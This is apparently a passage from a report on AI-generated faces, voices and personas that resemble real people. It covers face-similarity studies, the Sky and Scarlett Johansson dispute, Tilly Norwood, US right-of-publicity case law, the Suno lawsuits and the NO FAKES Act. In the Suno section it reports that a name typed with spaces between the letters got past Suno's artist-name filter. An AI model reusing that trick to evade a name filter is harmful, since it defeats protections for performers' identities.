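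The resemblance was much harder to detect in single pictures and was clear only in the average of many pictures of the same invented person. CemiFace scored 53.7 picture by picture, and without the copies it scored 49, which is chance level. A persona with hundreds of published pictures could therefore have a real person's underlying face even if no single picture looks like a copy.

Scaled Overlap is limited as evidence in a dispute because it describes a whole set of faces, so it can't establish that a particular one came from a particular person. Calculating it also requires the generator's training pictures, which companies often don't disclose.

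### Descriptions that lead to a famous face

An image generator may produce a famous person's face even when the prompt names nobody. If one actress appears in a large share of the captioned training images that fit a description, a generator given that description will tend to produce faces that resemble hers. Similarly, a language model writing about a fictional retired baker tends to give the character the home town of the best-known retired baker.

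The evidence for this route is thinner and mostly indirect. HyperFace shows that training pictures don't all have equal influence. Its generator learned from three collections, but its invented people scored 0.0 for overlap with one of them and about 15 with each of the others. That comparison is between whole collections, so it provides little evidence about individual celebrities.

An easy, direct test would be to generate 1,000 faces from the same description, changing only the starting noise, and compare each one with a gallery of 1,000 celebrities. At one false match per million comparisons, chance alone should produce about one match. Ten matches with the same actress would mean that the description tends to produce her likeness, whether or not the person who wrote it had her in mind.

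### Blended faces

People can recognize several faces in one blend. In *How Much Face Identity Information Is Required for Face Recognition?*, Zhao and Bülthoff scanned the faces of 20 colleagues in three dimensions and averaged them in threes. They showed 30 of these blends to 31 other colleagues, who knew the 20 people and had just seen each scan with its name. For each blend, participants wrote down whose faces they thought were in it. On average they got 1.5 of the three right, compared with 0.45 for random guessing. When they could see the original scans next to the blend, they found about two of the three.

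Earlier experiments had suggested that a face must make up at least 40% of a blend before anyone recognizes it. Those experiments usually mixed two people and made participants choose between them, so participants chose the stronger face even if they could see both. Zhao and Bülthoff avoided this by showing a blend beside a single face and asking whether that face was in it. They increased the number of faces in the blend from two to 16. Participants still did better than chance with eight faces, when each made up 12.5% of the blend. With ten faces, according to Max Planck Neuroscience's *How Little Information Do We Need to Recognize a Face?*, performance fell to chance. Participants who knew the people did better than those who did not.

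A maker who averages five real faces, each contributing 20%, therefore can't count on hiding any of those people from their friends. But the experiments probably make recognition look easier than it is outside the laboratory, because participants in the first one were looking for likenesses and knew that every answer was among 20 names. Somebody scrolling past an advertisement has no list and no reason to search. *How much identity information is necessary for familiar face recognition?*, a conference abstract on blends of two celebrities, adds that averaging many faces reduces the noise specific to each one, which may help people recognize them.

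Image generators don't average a handful of scans, so it is harder to identify the sources of a generated face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues took the ten real photographs closest to each synthetic face and counted the people in them, most often finding between six and eight. In most sets, one person dominated the ten in fewer than 5% of cases. The researchers conclude that synthetic faces typically draw on several people. But the photographs closest to a real stranger's would also show several people, without the stranger being a blend of them. The count is better evidence that most synthetic faces do not copy one person than of who their sources are.

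### Sky and Scarlett Johansson

OpenAI introduced Sky in September 2023 as one of five voices for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen*, the company spent five months selecting the voices with casting directors and talent agencies, and each voice came from a professional actor. Sky became controversial in May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a more conversational version of the assistant. On the day of the release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted only the word "her" on X, the title of a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson.

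Johansson then said that Altman had twice tried to license her voice, most recently two days before the launch, saying it would comfort people who were wary of AI. She had declined. She called Sky "eerily similar" to her own voice and said that her closest friends could not tell the two apart. OpenAI announced on 20 May that it would pause Sky (Grantham-Philips, 2024). The company apologized to Johansson for not communicating better but denied that Sky imitated her. It told Fortune (2024) that Sky's voice belonged to a different actress, whom it had cast before anyone contacted Johansson. It would not name the actress, citing her privacy and safety.

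The radio network NPR asked forensic voice experts at Arizona State University to compare Scarlett Johansson's voice with Sky, a ChatGPT voice. According to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), the team used several AI models to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others were, so about a dozen actresses were at least as close. The models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar to Sky than Johansson was.

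The team also found that Sky's voice was slightly higher in pitch and more expressive and Johansson's was slightly breathier, but that the estimated length of the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nasal passages) was identical. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) reported a second analysis that also found no match.

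These results count against the idea that OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice, because a clone should have come out closer to her than to Hathaway or Russell. They are weaker evidence about whether OpenAI looked for an actress who sounded like her. An actress chosen at random from the 600 would have had a 2% chance of being as close to Johansson as Sky was, so even a search certain to find someone that close would make the result only 50 times as probable as a random choice would. Casting isn't random, though, and a request for a warm, friendly female voice would favour the same part of the range with or without Johansson in mind.

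The other evidence is mixed. Altman had called *Her* his favourite film about AI, but it is not known whether he mentioned Johansson to the people who ran the casting. OpenAI says that he did not follow the casting closely and left it to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati told NPR that she hadn't known what Johansson sounded like. The Washington Post first reported that the company had hired the actress months before Altman approached Johansson. If that is right, his approaches can't have prompted the choice of voice, though an earlier liking for the film could have.

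Acoustically, Hathaway's and Russell's voices were at least as similar to Sky's as Johansson's was, yet the public heard Johansson. Sky had been available for eight months before the demonstration. Altman's post led listeners to listen for Johansson, much as a printed key told readers of a roman à clef which real people the characters represented. Acoustic measurements alone would miss this effect, while listeners' judgments alone would lead researchers to attribute to the voice a resemblance that came partly from the post.

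The pause also hurt the unnamed actress. If OpenAI's account is accurate, she spoke in her own voice, and the company stopped using it because it sounded like a more famous woman's. A rule based on resemblance alone would always produce that result. American courts avoid it in voice imitation cases by considering whether the imitation was deliberate.

### Tilly Norwood and Briony Monroe

Monroe, a 28-year-old Scottish actress, told STV News that she had to sit down when she first saw Norwood. People around her reacted the same way. She thought the resemblance was strongest in one medieval-themed picture on Norwood's Instagram page, and said that the character "changes in every single clip and picture". Her union, Equity, told Bradley that it was supporting a member who believed that both her image and her performance had been used to create Norwood without her permission.

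Particle6 replied that it had not used Monroe's "likeness, image, voice, or personal data" in any way, that any resemblance was coincidental and that it had developed Norwood "entirely from scratch". This can all be true of what its staff did. Staff who type a description into an image generator are working from scratch in the ordinary sense, but the generator may have learned from photographs of Monroe, and they would probably not know. Particle6 is therefore in a better position to say whether it supplied a reference picture than to say what the model had memorized.

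Coincidence is a serious possibility even among performers alone. The American union SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, according to Smith. At one false match per million, a generated face has about a 15% chance of accidentally matching at least one of them. If Monroe is right that Norwood's face changes from picture to picture, there are more chances for a match. Twenty pictures as different from each other as strangers would produce about three accidental matches among the same 160,000 people. Norwood's pictures are surely more alike than that, so the expected number is below three but above that for one picture. Picking the picture that looks most like Monroe makes a coincidence more likely still.

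The charge that Norwood is a composite is hard to reconcile with Monroe's claim. Smith quotes the former child actor Mara Wilson, who said the face was made from hundreds of young women. If they had contributed equally, each would account for less than 1% of the face, far below the 12.5% at which Zhao and Bülthoff's participants could still recognize a person. Either Monroe made up a large part of a very uneven mixture, or her resemblance to Norwood has nothing to do with the mixture.

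A comparison like the one in Arizona would help separate these possibilities. An analyst could average the embeddings of all Norwood's published pictures, do the same for Monroe, and rank Monroe among several thousand actresses of similar age and colouring by similarity to Norwood. Averaging would prevent a single well-chosen picture from deciding the result, and it would detect the kind of resemblance that appeared in CemiFace only across many images. A rank in the middle of the list would nearly rule out the claim. First place would support the claim but not prove it, because some actress would rank first in any case.

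Monroe's dispute with Particle6 remains unresolved. Equity has taken legal advice on her behalf, but no lawsuit appears to have followed. In July 2026, after a backlash against plans for Norwood to star in a feature film, *Misaligned*, Van der Velden defended the project in an interview, saying that "Tilly was made to be a talking point" (BNN Bloomberg, *Creator defends AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash*, 2026). On the character's website, *Tilly Norwood*, Particle6 now presents her as an "awareness project" and calls for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure.

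### What intimate-image law leaves open

Most disputes over resemblance are about money or reputation, but under the law on intimate images made or shared without consent, resemblance can determine whether a person is guilty. Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examined this law in England and Wales and in the United States. It covers an image of an adult only if the image shows a real, identifiable person. A generated image of a fictional woman, for example, is not legally an intimate image of anyone.

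Mai and colleagues found that existing guidance does not specify how similar a generated image must be to a person before that person counts as identifiable. They cite a 2024 study by Shahreza and Marcel that argues against relying on a similarity score threshold to decide this. Shahreza and Marcel found synthetic faces that matched real training faces in all six sets they examined. When people looked at the matched pairs, some contained no visible face, and reviewers disagreed about whether others looked alike. The phantom matches that Borsukiewicz and colleagues found two years later strengthen the case against a threshold.

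It is also unsettled which features count. Forensic examiners identify people in photographs by skin marks, tattoos, and the patterns of knuckles and veins. Mai and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone has studied these features in synthetic images or whether they remain reliable there. They may not be, because a face swap joins one person's face to a body that may belong to someone else, and a generator can invent a mole as easily as reproduce one.

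The guidance also doesn't specify whether an automated tool has to reach the same decisions as a human investigator. Kang and colleagues (2026) found that people's judgments of whether an altered face was still the same person diverged from similarity scores, although they altered the faces with older techniques than today's generators. If the two disagree, a court needs to know which one to follow, because a woman whose colleagues all recognize her is harmed even if her score falls below the threshold.

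The choice of audience matters here too. Mai and colleagues cite a study of the forum 4chan in which non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets of AI-generated nude images, up from 4.7% in earlier research. Many targets now come from the user's own social circle. A check against 1,000 celebrities produces few false alarms, but it would miss all of these non-celebrity targets.

Evidence from the model itself might sometimes replace evidence of resemblance. Researchers have developed tests of whether a model trained on a particular picture and, more recently, tests of whether it trained on any pictures of a particular person. Mai and colleagues say that legal use would require high confidence at very low false positive rates, which the picture tests don't consistently achieve. The tests work better on small add-on files trained on a few images than on large general models. They could therefore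 help someone whose face a stranger has built into such a file, but they would help an actress in Monroe's position much less, and she would also need access to the model.

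## Right of publicity when identity is only evoked

In the United States, a person who recognizes herself in a commercial character usually must rely on the right of publicity. This right comes from state statutes and court decisions, so it differs from state to state. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, concerns only digital replicas. JD Supra's *Name That Artist* describes the right as covering a person's name, appearance or any other indication of identity, such as a voice. Most personas have an invented name and are not based on a photograph, so a claim against one depends on how broadly courts read "any other indication."

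### What a claimant has to prove

California has two versions of the right. Under the version that judges developed, a claimant must show that the defendant used her identity without her consent, that the defendant gained from the use and that it injured her. Section 3344 of the state's Civil Code covers the use of a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising. A claimant under the statute must also show that the defendant acted knowingly, whereas an innocent mistake is no defence to the judge-made claim. A claimant need not be famous. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), a federal judge allowed ordinary users to sue after Facebook put their names and profile pictures into advertisements that it showed to their friends.

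Under the California statute, a photograph counts as showing someone if she is "readily identifiable", which means that a viewer "with the naked eye can reasonably determine" that the person in the photograph is the person complaining. The viewer only has to compare one picture with one claimant, and does not have to think of her unprompted. The definition also assumes that a camera recorded somebody. A generated face may depict no real person, so someone who happens to look like it could pass the comparison even though the picture does not show her.

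The law doesn't fix how many people must recognize the claimant. The standard in J. Thomas McCarthy's treatise, which courts often follow, is recognition by more than a trivial number of ordinary viewers. New York's highest court accepted recognition by very few people in *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984). An advertisement for a cellulite product showed a naked woman and child bathing, seen from behind. Susan Cohen's husband saw it in a magazine and recognized his wife and daughter. The court let the case go to a jury because hair, build and posture can identify someone whose face doesn't show.

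The number of people who recognize the claimant matters more when she says that a company traded on her fame. Her husband's recognition shows that she has reason to be upset, but not that her identity helped to sell anything.

### A car, a catchphrase and two voices

Lothar Motschenbacher was a professional racing driver whose cars were always red, with a narrow white pinstripe and an oval white patch behind the number 11. Other drivers' cars had round patches and no such pinstripe. In 1970 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds made a television commercial for Winston cigarettes from a photograph of cars on a track, with Motschenbacher's in the foreground. The makers changed his number to 71 and added a spoiler with the word "Winston" on it, but left the pinstripe and oval patch unchanged. His face was not visible, and the trial judge ruled that nobody could identify the driver. In *Motschenbacher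 v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (1974), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that ruling. Some viewers had recognized the car and inferred that he was driving it.

The cue in *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983) was the phrase "Here's Johnny", which an announcer had used to introduce the television host Johnny Carson for more than twenty years. A Michigan businessman, who admitted he had Carson in mind, named a line of portable toilets after the phrase and added the slogan "The World's Foremost Commodian". The federal appeals court for Michigan ruled for Carson, two to one. The court said that selling "J. William Carson" toilets would not have violated his right of publicity, although that name was closer to his legal name, because the public would not have thought of the celebrity. On this reasoning, whether a detail evokes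 a person depends on whom the public associates with it, not on whether it matches his legal name.

Judge Cornelia Kennedy dissented. She thought the phrase was merely associated with Carson, since his announcer, Ed McMahon, was the one who said it. She also objected that the ruling took a common expression out of general use. The rower's catchphrase, "The bread won't row itself," is a weaker case than Carson's because few people have heard it, but a stronger one because it isn't a common expression.

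The Ninth Circuit next extended protection to imitated voices in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). In 1985 an advertising agency working for Ford wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance," which she had recorded, in a commercial. When her agent refused, the agency, which had permission to use the song, hired Ula Hedwig, a former backup singer for Midler, and told her to sound as much like the record as she could. Midler's friends and acquaintances thought she was singing. The court found that the statute did not help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's, but it let the judge-made claim proceed. That claim requires that the voice be distinctive and widely known, and that the defendant deliberately imitated it to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

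Tom Waits, a singer known for his rough voice, refused on principle to make commercials. In 1988 Frito-Lay broadcast a radio advertisement for Doritos in which Stephen Carter, a musician who had performed Waits's songs for years, imitated him. The advertising agency's lawyer had warned that Waits might sue but expected him to lose, because nobody owns a musical style. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation, and the Ninth Circuit upheld those awards in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). The lawyer was right about style, but the jury had found that the advertisement copied Waits's voice. Voice and style are hard to separate in practice because growling, phrasing and timing belong to both.

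Any claim by Scarlett Johansson over ChatGPT's voice Sky would depend in part on how the actress was cast, because the imitation must be deliberate. An actress who happens to sound like Johansson does not break the rule by using her natural voice.

### A robot at a game board

*White v. Samsung* (1992) extended the right to cover a person identified by a combination of ordinary cues, not just by a single distinctive one. Samsung ran a series of magazine advertisements set in the future, each joking that the Samsung product shown would still be working. In one, a robot in a blonde wig, a gown and large jewellery stood beside the game board of *Wheel of Fortune*, the television show where Vanna White turned the letters. The caption called the show the longest-running game show in 2012 A.D. Samsung referred to the picture as the "Vanna White" ad. White had neither consented nor been paid.

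The Ninth Circuit agreed with Samsung that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under the statute, but it revived her judge-made claim because an advertiser can use someone's identity by many means. The majority considered how many people fit each added cue, without calculating probabilities. Many women wear blonde hair, a long gown and big jewellery, and others dressed that way may turn letters, perhaps at Scrabble. But only White did these things on the set of *Wheel of Fortune*: "She is the only one." A jury later awarded her $403,000.

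Judge Alex Kozinski wrote a well-known dissent when the full court declined to rehear the case in 1993. He argued that the robot would evoke nobody in particular without the game board, and that with the board, a brunette, a man in a dress or a monkey in a wig would evoke White just as well. The association with White therefore came almost entirely from the board, which belonged to the show. In his view, the majority had given White an exclusive right in what she did for a living, whereas the law had previously protected what she looked like and who she was.

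The overlap between the details supports Kozinski on this point, because the wig and gown add almost no information once the audience knows that a figure is turning letters on the Wheel of Fortune set. But the ad could still identify Vanna White, because a job that only one person holds identifies that person. McGill found this when readers in his home village recognized the new owner of the convenience store.

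Most of Kozinski's dissent is about the harm the ruling would do to later writers and artists, who all borrow from what came before them. He argued that the majority had made it unlawful for an advertiser merely to remind the public of a celebrity, with no exception for parody and none of the limits that copyright law places on ownership. His argument is a weaker defense of a company that uses a celebrity to sell video recorders than of a satirist, and the majority relied on that difference. It applies more strongly to generated characters, which often fill roles (the game-show hostess, the late-night host) that the public associates with one or two people. If evoking a role is enough for liability, the first famous holder of a role could object to every later character who fills it.

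In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who had played the regular customers Norm and Cliff in the television comedy *Cheers*, objected to two robots named Hank and Bob that Host had put in its airport copies of the show's bar. The actors said that the robots looked like them. Host had a licence from Paramount, which owned the characters. The trial judge found no resemblance between the robots and the actors except that one of each pair was heavier. The Ninth Circuit sent the case to a jury, holding that an actor keeps the right to his own likeness even when a studio owns the part. Kozinski dissented again after the decision. People could identify the actors largely from the robots' places at the bar, as they could identify White from the game board.

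In *Newcombe v. Adolf Coors* (1998), the Ninth Circuit left a jury to decide whether a drawing of a pitcher was "readily identifiable" as Don Newcombe, a former Dodgers pitcher and a recovering alcoholic. The drawing, part of a *Sports Illustrated* advertisement for Killian's Irish Red beer, showed an old-time baseball game in which the players wore no real team's uniform. Newcombe, his family, friends and former teammates all recognized him in it. The artist had worked from a newspaper photograph of Newcombe at the 1949 World Series and had changed his number from 36 to 39. The court gave most weight to the pitcher's stance, because the evidence suggested that nobody else wound up that way.

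Most of these appeals decided only that a jury should hear the claim, so they set a low bar for bringing a claim and no standard for winning one. In each case, the maker had also started with the claimant. R.J. Reynolds used a picture of Motschenbacher's own car, Ford's agency had telephoned Midler's agent, and the artist for the beer advertisement worked from a photograph of Newcombe. The courts therefore never had to decide how to treat a chance resemblance, which a generated persona may have.

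### A young woman on a beach

New York's statute is narrower than California's judge-made right. It covers the use of a person's name, portrait, picture or voice in advertising or trade, but a portrait need not be exact. In *Ali v. Playgirl* (1978), a federal judge in New York ruled for the boxer Muhammad Ali over a magazine drawing of a naked Black man in the corner of a boxing ring. The man's features resembled Ali's, and the accompanying verse called him "the Greatest", Ali's name for himself.

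The actress Lindsay Lohan had fewer distinctive cues to rely on when she sued Take-Two, the publisher of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The game includes a character called Lacey Jonas, an actress who hides from photographers, and Take-Two also used artwork of a blonde woman in a bikini taking a selfie and making a peace sign. Lohan said that the hair, clothes, jewellery, phone and gesture all pointed to her. In *Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive* (2018), New York's highest court accepted that a computer-generated figure can be a "portrait" but dismissed the claim because the pictures showed a generic woman in her twenties with no particular identifying features. The court treated the artwork as satire of the typical modern young woman at the beach.

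The outcome depended on how many other people the details fit. Many women on a beach could fit the description of a blonde with a phone and a raised hand, and many actresses hide from photographers. Lohan's famous peace sign might have helped her claim more if fewer people made it. The judges decided this by looking at the pictures, without surveying players. A survey could have come out differently, because many buyers knew the gossip about Lohan and may have had her in mind before they saw Jonas in the game.

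Some claims concern whose likeness was used to design a character rather than what viewers see. The actress Q'orianka Kilcher accused Disney and the director James Cameron of using her face to design the main character of *Avatar*. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit but allowed her to amend it, according to Law360's *Disney, Cameron Beat Actress' 'Avatar' Likeness Suit, For Now*.

### The transformative-use test

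A character can be recognizable and still lawful, because the First Amendment protects creative work about real people. California's Supreme Court set out how to weigh the two interests in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), a dispute over T-shirts with charcoal drawings of the Three Stooges. A court works through the transformative-use test in this order:

1. It asks whether the celebrity's likeness is one of the "raw materials" from which the defendant made something new, or whether depicting the celebrity is the "very sum and substance" of the work.
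2. To answer, it looks at whether literal imitation or the artist's own additions predominate. The court compares amounts and does not judge artistic quality.
3. If the case is still close, it asks whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If the value comes from something else, such as the artist's skill or reputation, the court presumes that the First Amendment protects the work.

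Saderup lost because his drawings were skilled but conventional portraits, and people bought them because they showed the Stooges. The comic-book publisher DC won under the same test in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003). Its villains Johnny and Edgar Autumn had long white hair and albino features and plainly alluded to the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, but they were half human and half worm. The court treated any resemblance as raw material for caricature, although readers were surely meant to notice it.

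Changing the name does not make a likeness transformative. A college football video game left players' names off the jerseys and gave each player a false home town, but its Arizona State quarterback had the same number, height, weight, home state, hairstyle and throwing hand as the real one, Sam Keller. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit refused to dismiss Keller's claim, because the game showed him doing what he was known for, playing college football. The game's maker had built his likeness largely from a list of facts, as the writer of a persona brief does.

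*Hara v. Netflix*, a California appeal decided on 20 March 2026, concerned a much briefer appearance. Lance Hara, who performs as the drag queen Vicky Vox, said that Netflix had used Vox's likeness in *Q-Force*, an animated series about gay and transgender spies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Drag Queen's Right of Publicity Claim Against Netflix's Q-Force Rejected* reproduces much of the opinion. The complaint compared the character with a photograph of Vox and listed shared features: voluminous red-orange hair with a centre parting, defined and close-set eyebrows, cat-eye make-up, the shape of the face and nose, a full jaw, high cheekbones, a full figure, an outfit in the same shade of teal, and a bar in West Hollywood. A co-creator of the series had said publicly that every character was based on a real person.

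Many performers share each of these features, but the list is long, and the public statement suggests a source for the character. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the character was Vox, without deciding the question, and asked how the series had used her. The character sits with other drag queens at a union meeting, says nothing and flicks open a fan marked "Hot". She appears in profile for about a second, in full for about ten seconds and at the edge of the picture for about nine more, roughly 0.1% of the ten half-hour episodes. She is also on screen for about 12% of a 40-second trailer.

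The trial judge had let the suit continue, finding the use "fundamentally not expressive, and thus not transformative", according to a Motion Picture Association brief supporting Netflix. The appeal court disagreed, relying on Vox's own description of the character as a fixture of the bar. It reasoned that a character who makes the bar seem real is one of the raw materials of a larger story. The court added that even if the case were close, the series did not owe its value to Vox's fame.

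Vox replied that Netflix had shown her in the setting where she had become known. The court distinguished two video-game cases in which the games showed celebrities doing what had made them famous. Vox was known for hosting events and singing in a band, and the character did neither. The court also held that using the character in the trailer made no difference, because the test applies to the work and not its marketing.

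The Motion Picture Association, which supported Netflix, argued that films and series should have blanket protection, because producers cannot predict how a judge will weigh each likeness and will cut real people out to be safe. The court decided for Netflix under the case-by-case test, so that uncertainty remains for characters with larger parts. In *A Small Character Becomes a Big Win for Creative Freedom in California*, the lawyers Ball, Culp and Beldham read the decision as good news for video-game developers, whose worlds contain hundreds of minor characters that they compare to "walking furniture with limited dialogue options".

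That comparison helps a game studio more than the operator of a companion app, because the persona is often the main thing the app's customers pay for. A generated baker who sells bread in the background of a game is raw material for the game, but the same baker, with an identical face and history, comes close to being the sum and substance of an advice service when used as its only voice.

### Tony Twist in Missouri

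Missouri courts consider what the product is mainly for. Tony Twist was a professional hockey player with a reputation as an "enforcer", a player whose job is to fight. Todd McFarlane's comic book *Spawn* had a Mafia boss called Antonio Twistelli, known as Tony Twist. The character and the player looked nothing alike and had different lives, but McFarlane had told readers in print that he named characters after hockey players. That statement linked the character to the player, much as a printed key identified the real people behind the characters in a roman à clef.

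In *Doe v. TCI Cablevision* (2003), Missouri's Supreme Court rejected the transformative-use test, reasoning that it overlooks uses that are both expressive and commercial. The court instead asked which purpose predominates. Under this test, the First Amendment does not protect a product that mainly exploits the commercial value of someone's identity, even if it is also creative, but expression weighs more heavily when the product mainly comments on the person. The court found that the name of hockey player Tony Twist had become mostly a device to sell *Spawn* comics and related products. *Spawn*'s creator, Todd McFarlane, had marketed the comic to hockey fans, for example with branded pucks. The trial judge had set aside an earlier jury's award of $24.5 million to Twist. A second jury awarded him $15 million in 2004, and an appeal court upheld it.

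The claim over Twistelli would probably have failed in California, where an invented gangster who shares only a name and a taste for violence with a hockey player looks like a literary creation. The Missouri test is hard to apply because a comic book has no single purpose that a jury can measure. It is still useful for generated personas because it considers whether the operator expects to profit from people making the connection. An operator who never intended a connection would have a good defence in Missouri, where Twist had to show that the defendants used his name to gain a commercial advantage.

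### The lawsuits against Suno

Suno sells software that generates songs from text prompts. On 31 August 2026 the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued the company in federal court in Boston on behalf of a proposed class of musicians. Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action* reports that the complaint relies on publicity law and, for stored voice measurements, on Illinois's biometric privacy act, and that it makes no copyright claim.

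In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Isbell and the other plaintiffs say that when someone typed only a musician's name, Suno returned a song, a written description of it and a cover image. They argue that every identifying detail in the result must therefore come from choices Suno made when it built and trained the system. They say that none of their claims depends on a song copying a particular recording, and they disclaim ownership of any genre or style.

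Some of their examples are much stronger than others. The prompt "jason isbell" produced a song called "Paper Bell", which Suno described as "contemporary Americana singer-songwriter with fingerpicked acoustic guitar", a description that fits hundreds of performers. Michael Jackson's name, typed with spaces between the letters to get past Suno's filter, produced two 1980s-style dance tracks entitled "Glovebox Moonwalk", with a picture of a white glove and lyrics about a moonwalk and a glove. Only Jackson combines those details, and a listener who had never seen the prompt would identify him.

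For Snoop Dogg, Suno produced a West Coast rap called "Blue Bandana". The plaintiffs concede that "A blue bandana alone does not evoke a specific musician", but argue that the bandana, the delivery, the car and the palm tree together evoke him, as the wig and the game board did in White's case. They also compare two rappers from Chicago. Suno produced reflective hip-hop over soul samples from the legal name of the rapper Common, and harsh, minimal drill from Chief Keef's. This is good evidence that the model links each name to more than a city and a broad genre, but weaker evidence that the songs evoke the rappers themselves, since each could still be a competent example of a subgenre.

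Someone who types an artist's name into a prompt will hear a resemblance more readily than someone who hasn't seen the prompt, just as people heard Johansson in Sky after Altman's post. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which results to present. A fairer test would play the songs to fans who had not seen the prompts, mix in songs generated from genre descriptions, and ask the fans to name the artist each song sounds like. If they named Isbell no more often for "Paper Bell" than for an anonymous Americana track, the song would be too generic to identify him, like the character in Lohan's case.

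The plaintiffs could win without the court deciding whether any song evokes anyone. They call the name a "retrieval key" and argue that Suno profits from a product that responds to names. A ruling on that basis would have little bearing on personas whose prompts contain no names.

Suno says it does not use artists' names as a category in its training data and filters them out of prompts. When someone types "taylor swift" without spaces, the program offers "Pop", "Country", "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop" instead. This replaces a person with an archetype, which is what a cautious operator should do. The plaintiffs say the replacement doesn't always work, and that Suno rejected the name of the salsa singer Hector Lavoe but still produced a salsa song with bright, slightly nasal vocals like his.

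In early November, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports Suno's further arguments that the prompt is the user's act and not Suno's, that the software replaces names with genre descriptions, and that nobody can own a style. The plaintiffs respond to the argument about users by saying that Suno built the capability before anybody typed a name. In *Midler*, the advertiser chose the singer and gave the instruction, whereas with Suno the customer gives the instruction.

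Houghton (2026) reports in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* that sixteen more musicians joined the suit in an amended complaint on 24 November. There are now twenty named plaintiffs, including The Chicks and the estates of Willie Colón and Sam Moore. The amendment also covers Suno's newest model, v6, which the company says it trained only on licensed music. The plaintiffs argue that a record label's licence for a recording does not include the performer's identity, and that v6 still responds to names. For instance, the prompt "Willie Colón" produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics.

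Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion the next day "in light of the amended complaint". The motion attacked a complaint that the plaintiffs had since replaced, so the order does not resolve whether Suno broke the law, and Suno can renew its arguments against the new complaint.

Elvis Presley's rights holders sued Suno separately on 6 November, according to Vermeer (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*. They filed in federal court in California and added copyright claims. Henderson (2026), in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*, reports that they submitted nearly 50 recorded examples. Suno replied that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names. Eminem's rights owners have also sued in California, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.

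The Presley claim depends less than Isbell's on extending old cases. Tennessee's ELVIS Act defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the actual voice or a simulation. The plaintiffs can therefore avoid the difficulty Midler had with California's statute. They still have to show that listeners would attribute the voice to Presley, which may be harder because so many impersonators sing in his style.

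### The rower's chances

Suppose the rower was a text character in an advice app and the woman in Ormsquay sued under American law. At step (b), a former Olympic rower with a bakery, a court would probably see a type, as in *Lohan*, because few users would think of anyone in particular. At step (c) the town makes the description fit only the woman, and her neighbours would recognize her. But if the app had a million users spread evenly over a country of 60 million, only about 150 of them would live in Ormsquay, which may or may not be more than a trivial number. At step (d) the catchphrase makes her case more like Carson's, although his had been on national television for years and hers is known mainly to people who have heard her interviews. In New York she would lose at every step, since the app doesn't use her name, portrait, picture or voice. California's statute would not help her either,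 because the operator did not knowingly use her identity. Her best claim is the judge-made one, which has no such requirement, but she would still have to show that the operator used her identity at all, and a chance match is arguably not a use. Evidence that the catchphrase came from her interviews through the model's training data would answer that objection. The operator could then invoke the transformative-use test, but its prospects would be mixed. The character is the product itself rather than one element of a larger work, but customers who have never heard of the woman don't pay for the app because of her. If the operator kept the character unchanged after she complained, it could no longer claim that it didn't know about her.

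## Digital-replica laws and image rights outside the United States

American courts developed the right of publicity case by case, and eventually applied it when a racing car or a robot in a wig identified a real person. Laws written for AI mostly define what they cover in advance, usually realistic copies of someone's face or voice. A persona can clearly point to a real person without containing such a copy. Several other countries rely on older laws with a looser test, under which a picture is someone's portrait if people can recognize that person in it.

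### What counts as a replica under the NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591) would give every individual, famous or not, a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Living people could license the right for up to ten years at a time but could not sell it. Heirs could keep it for up to 70 years after the person's death if they continued to use the likeness publicly. The bill is the fourth version in about three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

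Under the bill, a digital replica must be "newly created" and "computer-generated". The imitation of Bette Midler's voice for Ford would not qualify, because a human singer produced the sound. A replica must also be "highly realistic", which excludes cartoons and most drawings, though the bill sets no measure of realism.

The replica must then be "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". California's statute defines the same phrase for photographs, but the Senate bill does not. A court would have to decide whether the person must be identifiable to the public, to the claimant's acquaintances or to someone comparing two pictures side by side. The bill doesn't define "voice" or "visual likeness" either, so it is unclear whether a walk or a pitcher's stance could be part of a likeness.

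The definition excludes names, life stories, home towns, catchphrases and anything a persona writes. The cases that stretched the right of publicity furthest would therefore probably fail under this bill. Motschenbacher's face was not visible in the cigarette commercial, Carson's claim rested on a phrase, Samsung's advertisement showed an obvious robot, and the beer advertisement showed a drawing of Newcombe.

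### Tools, knowledge and coincidence

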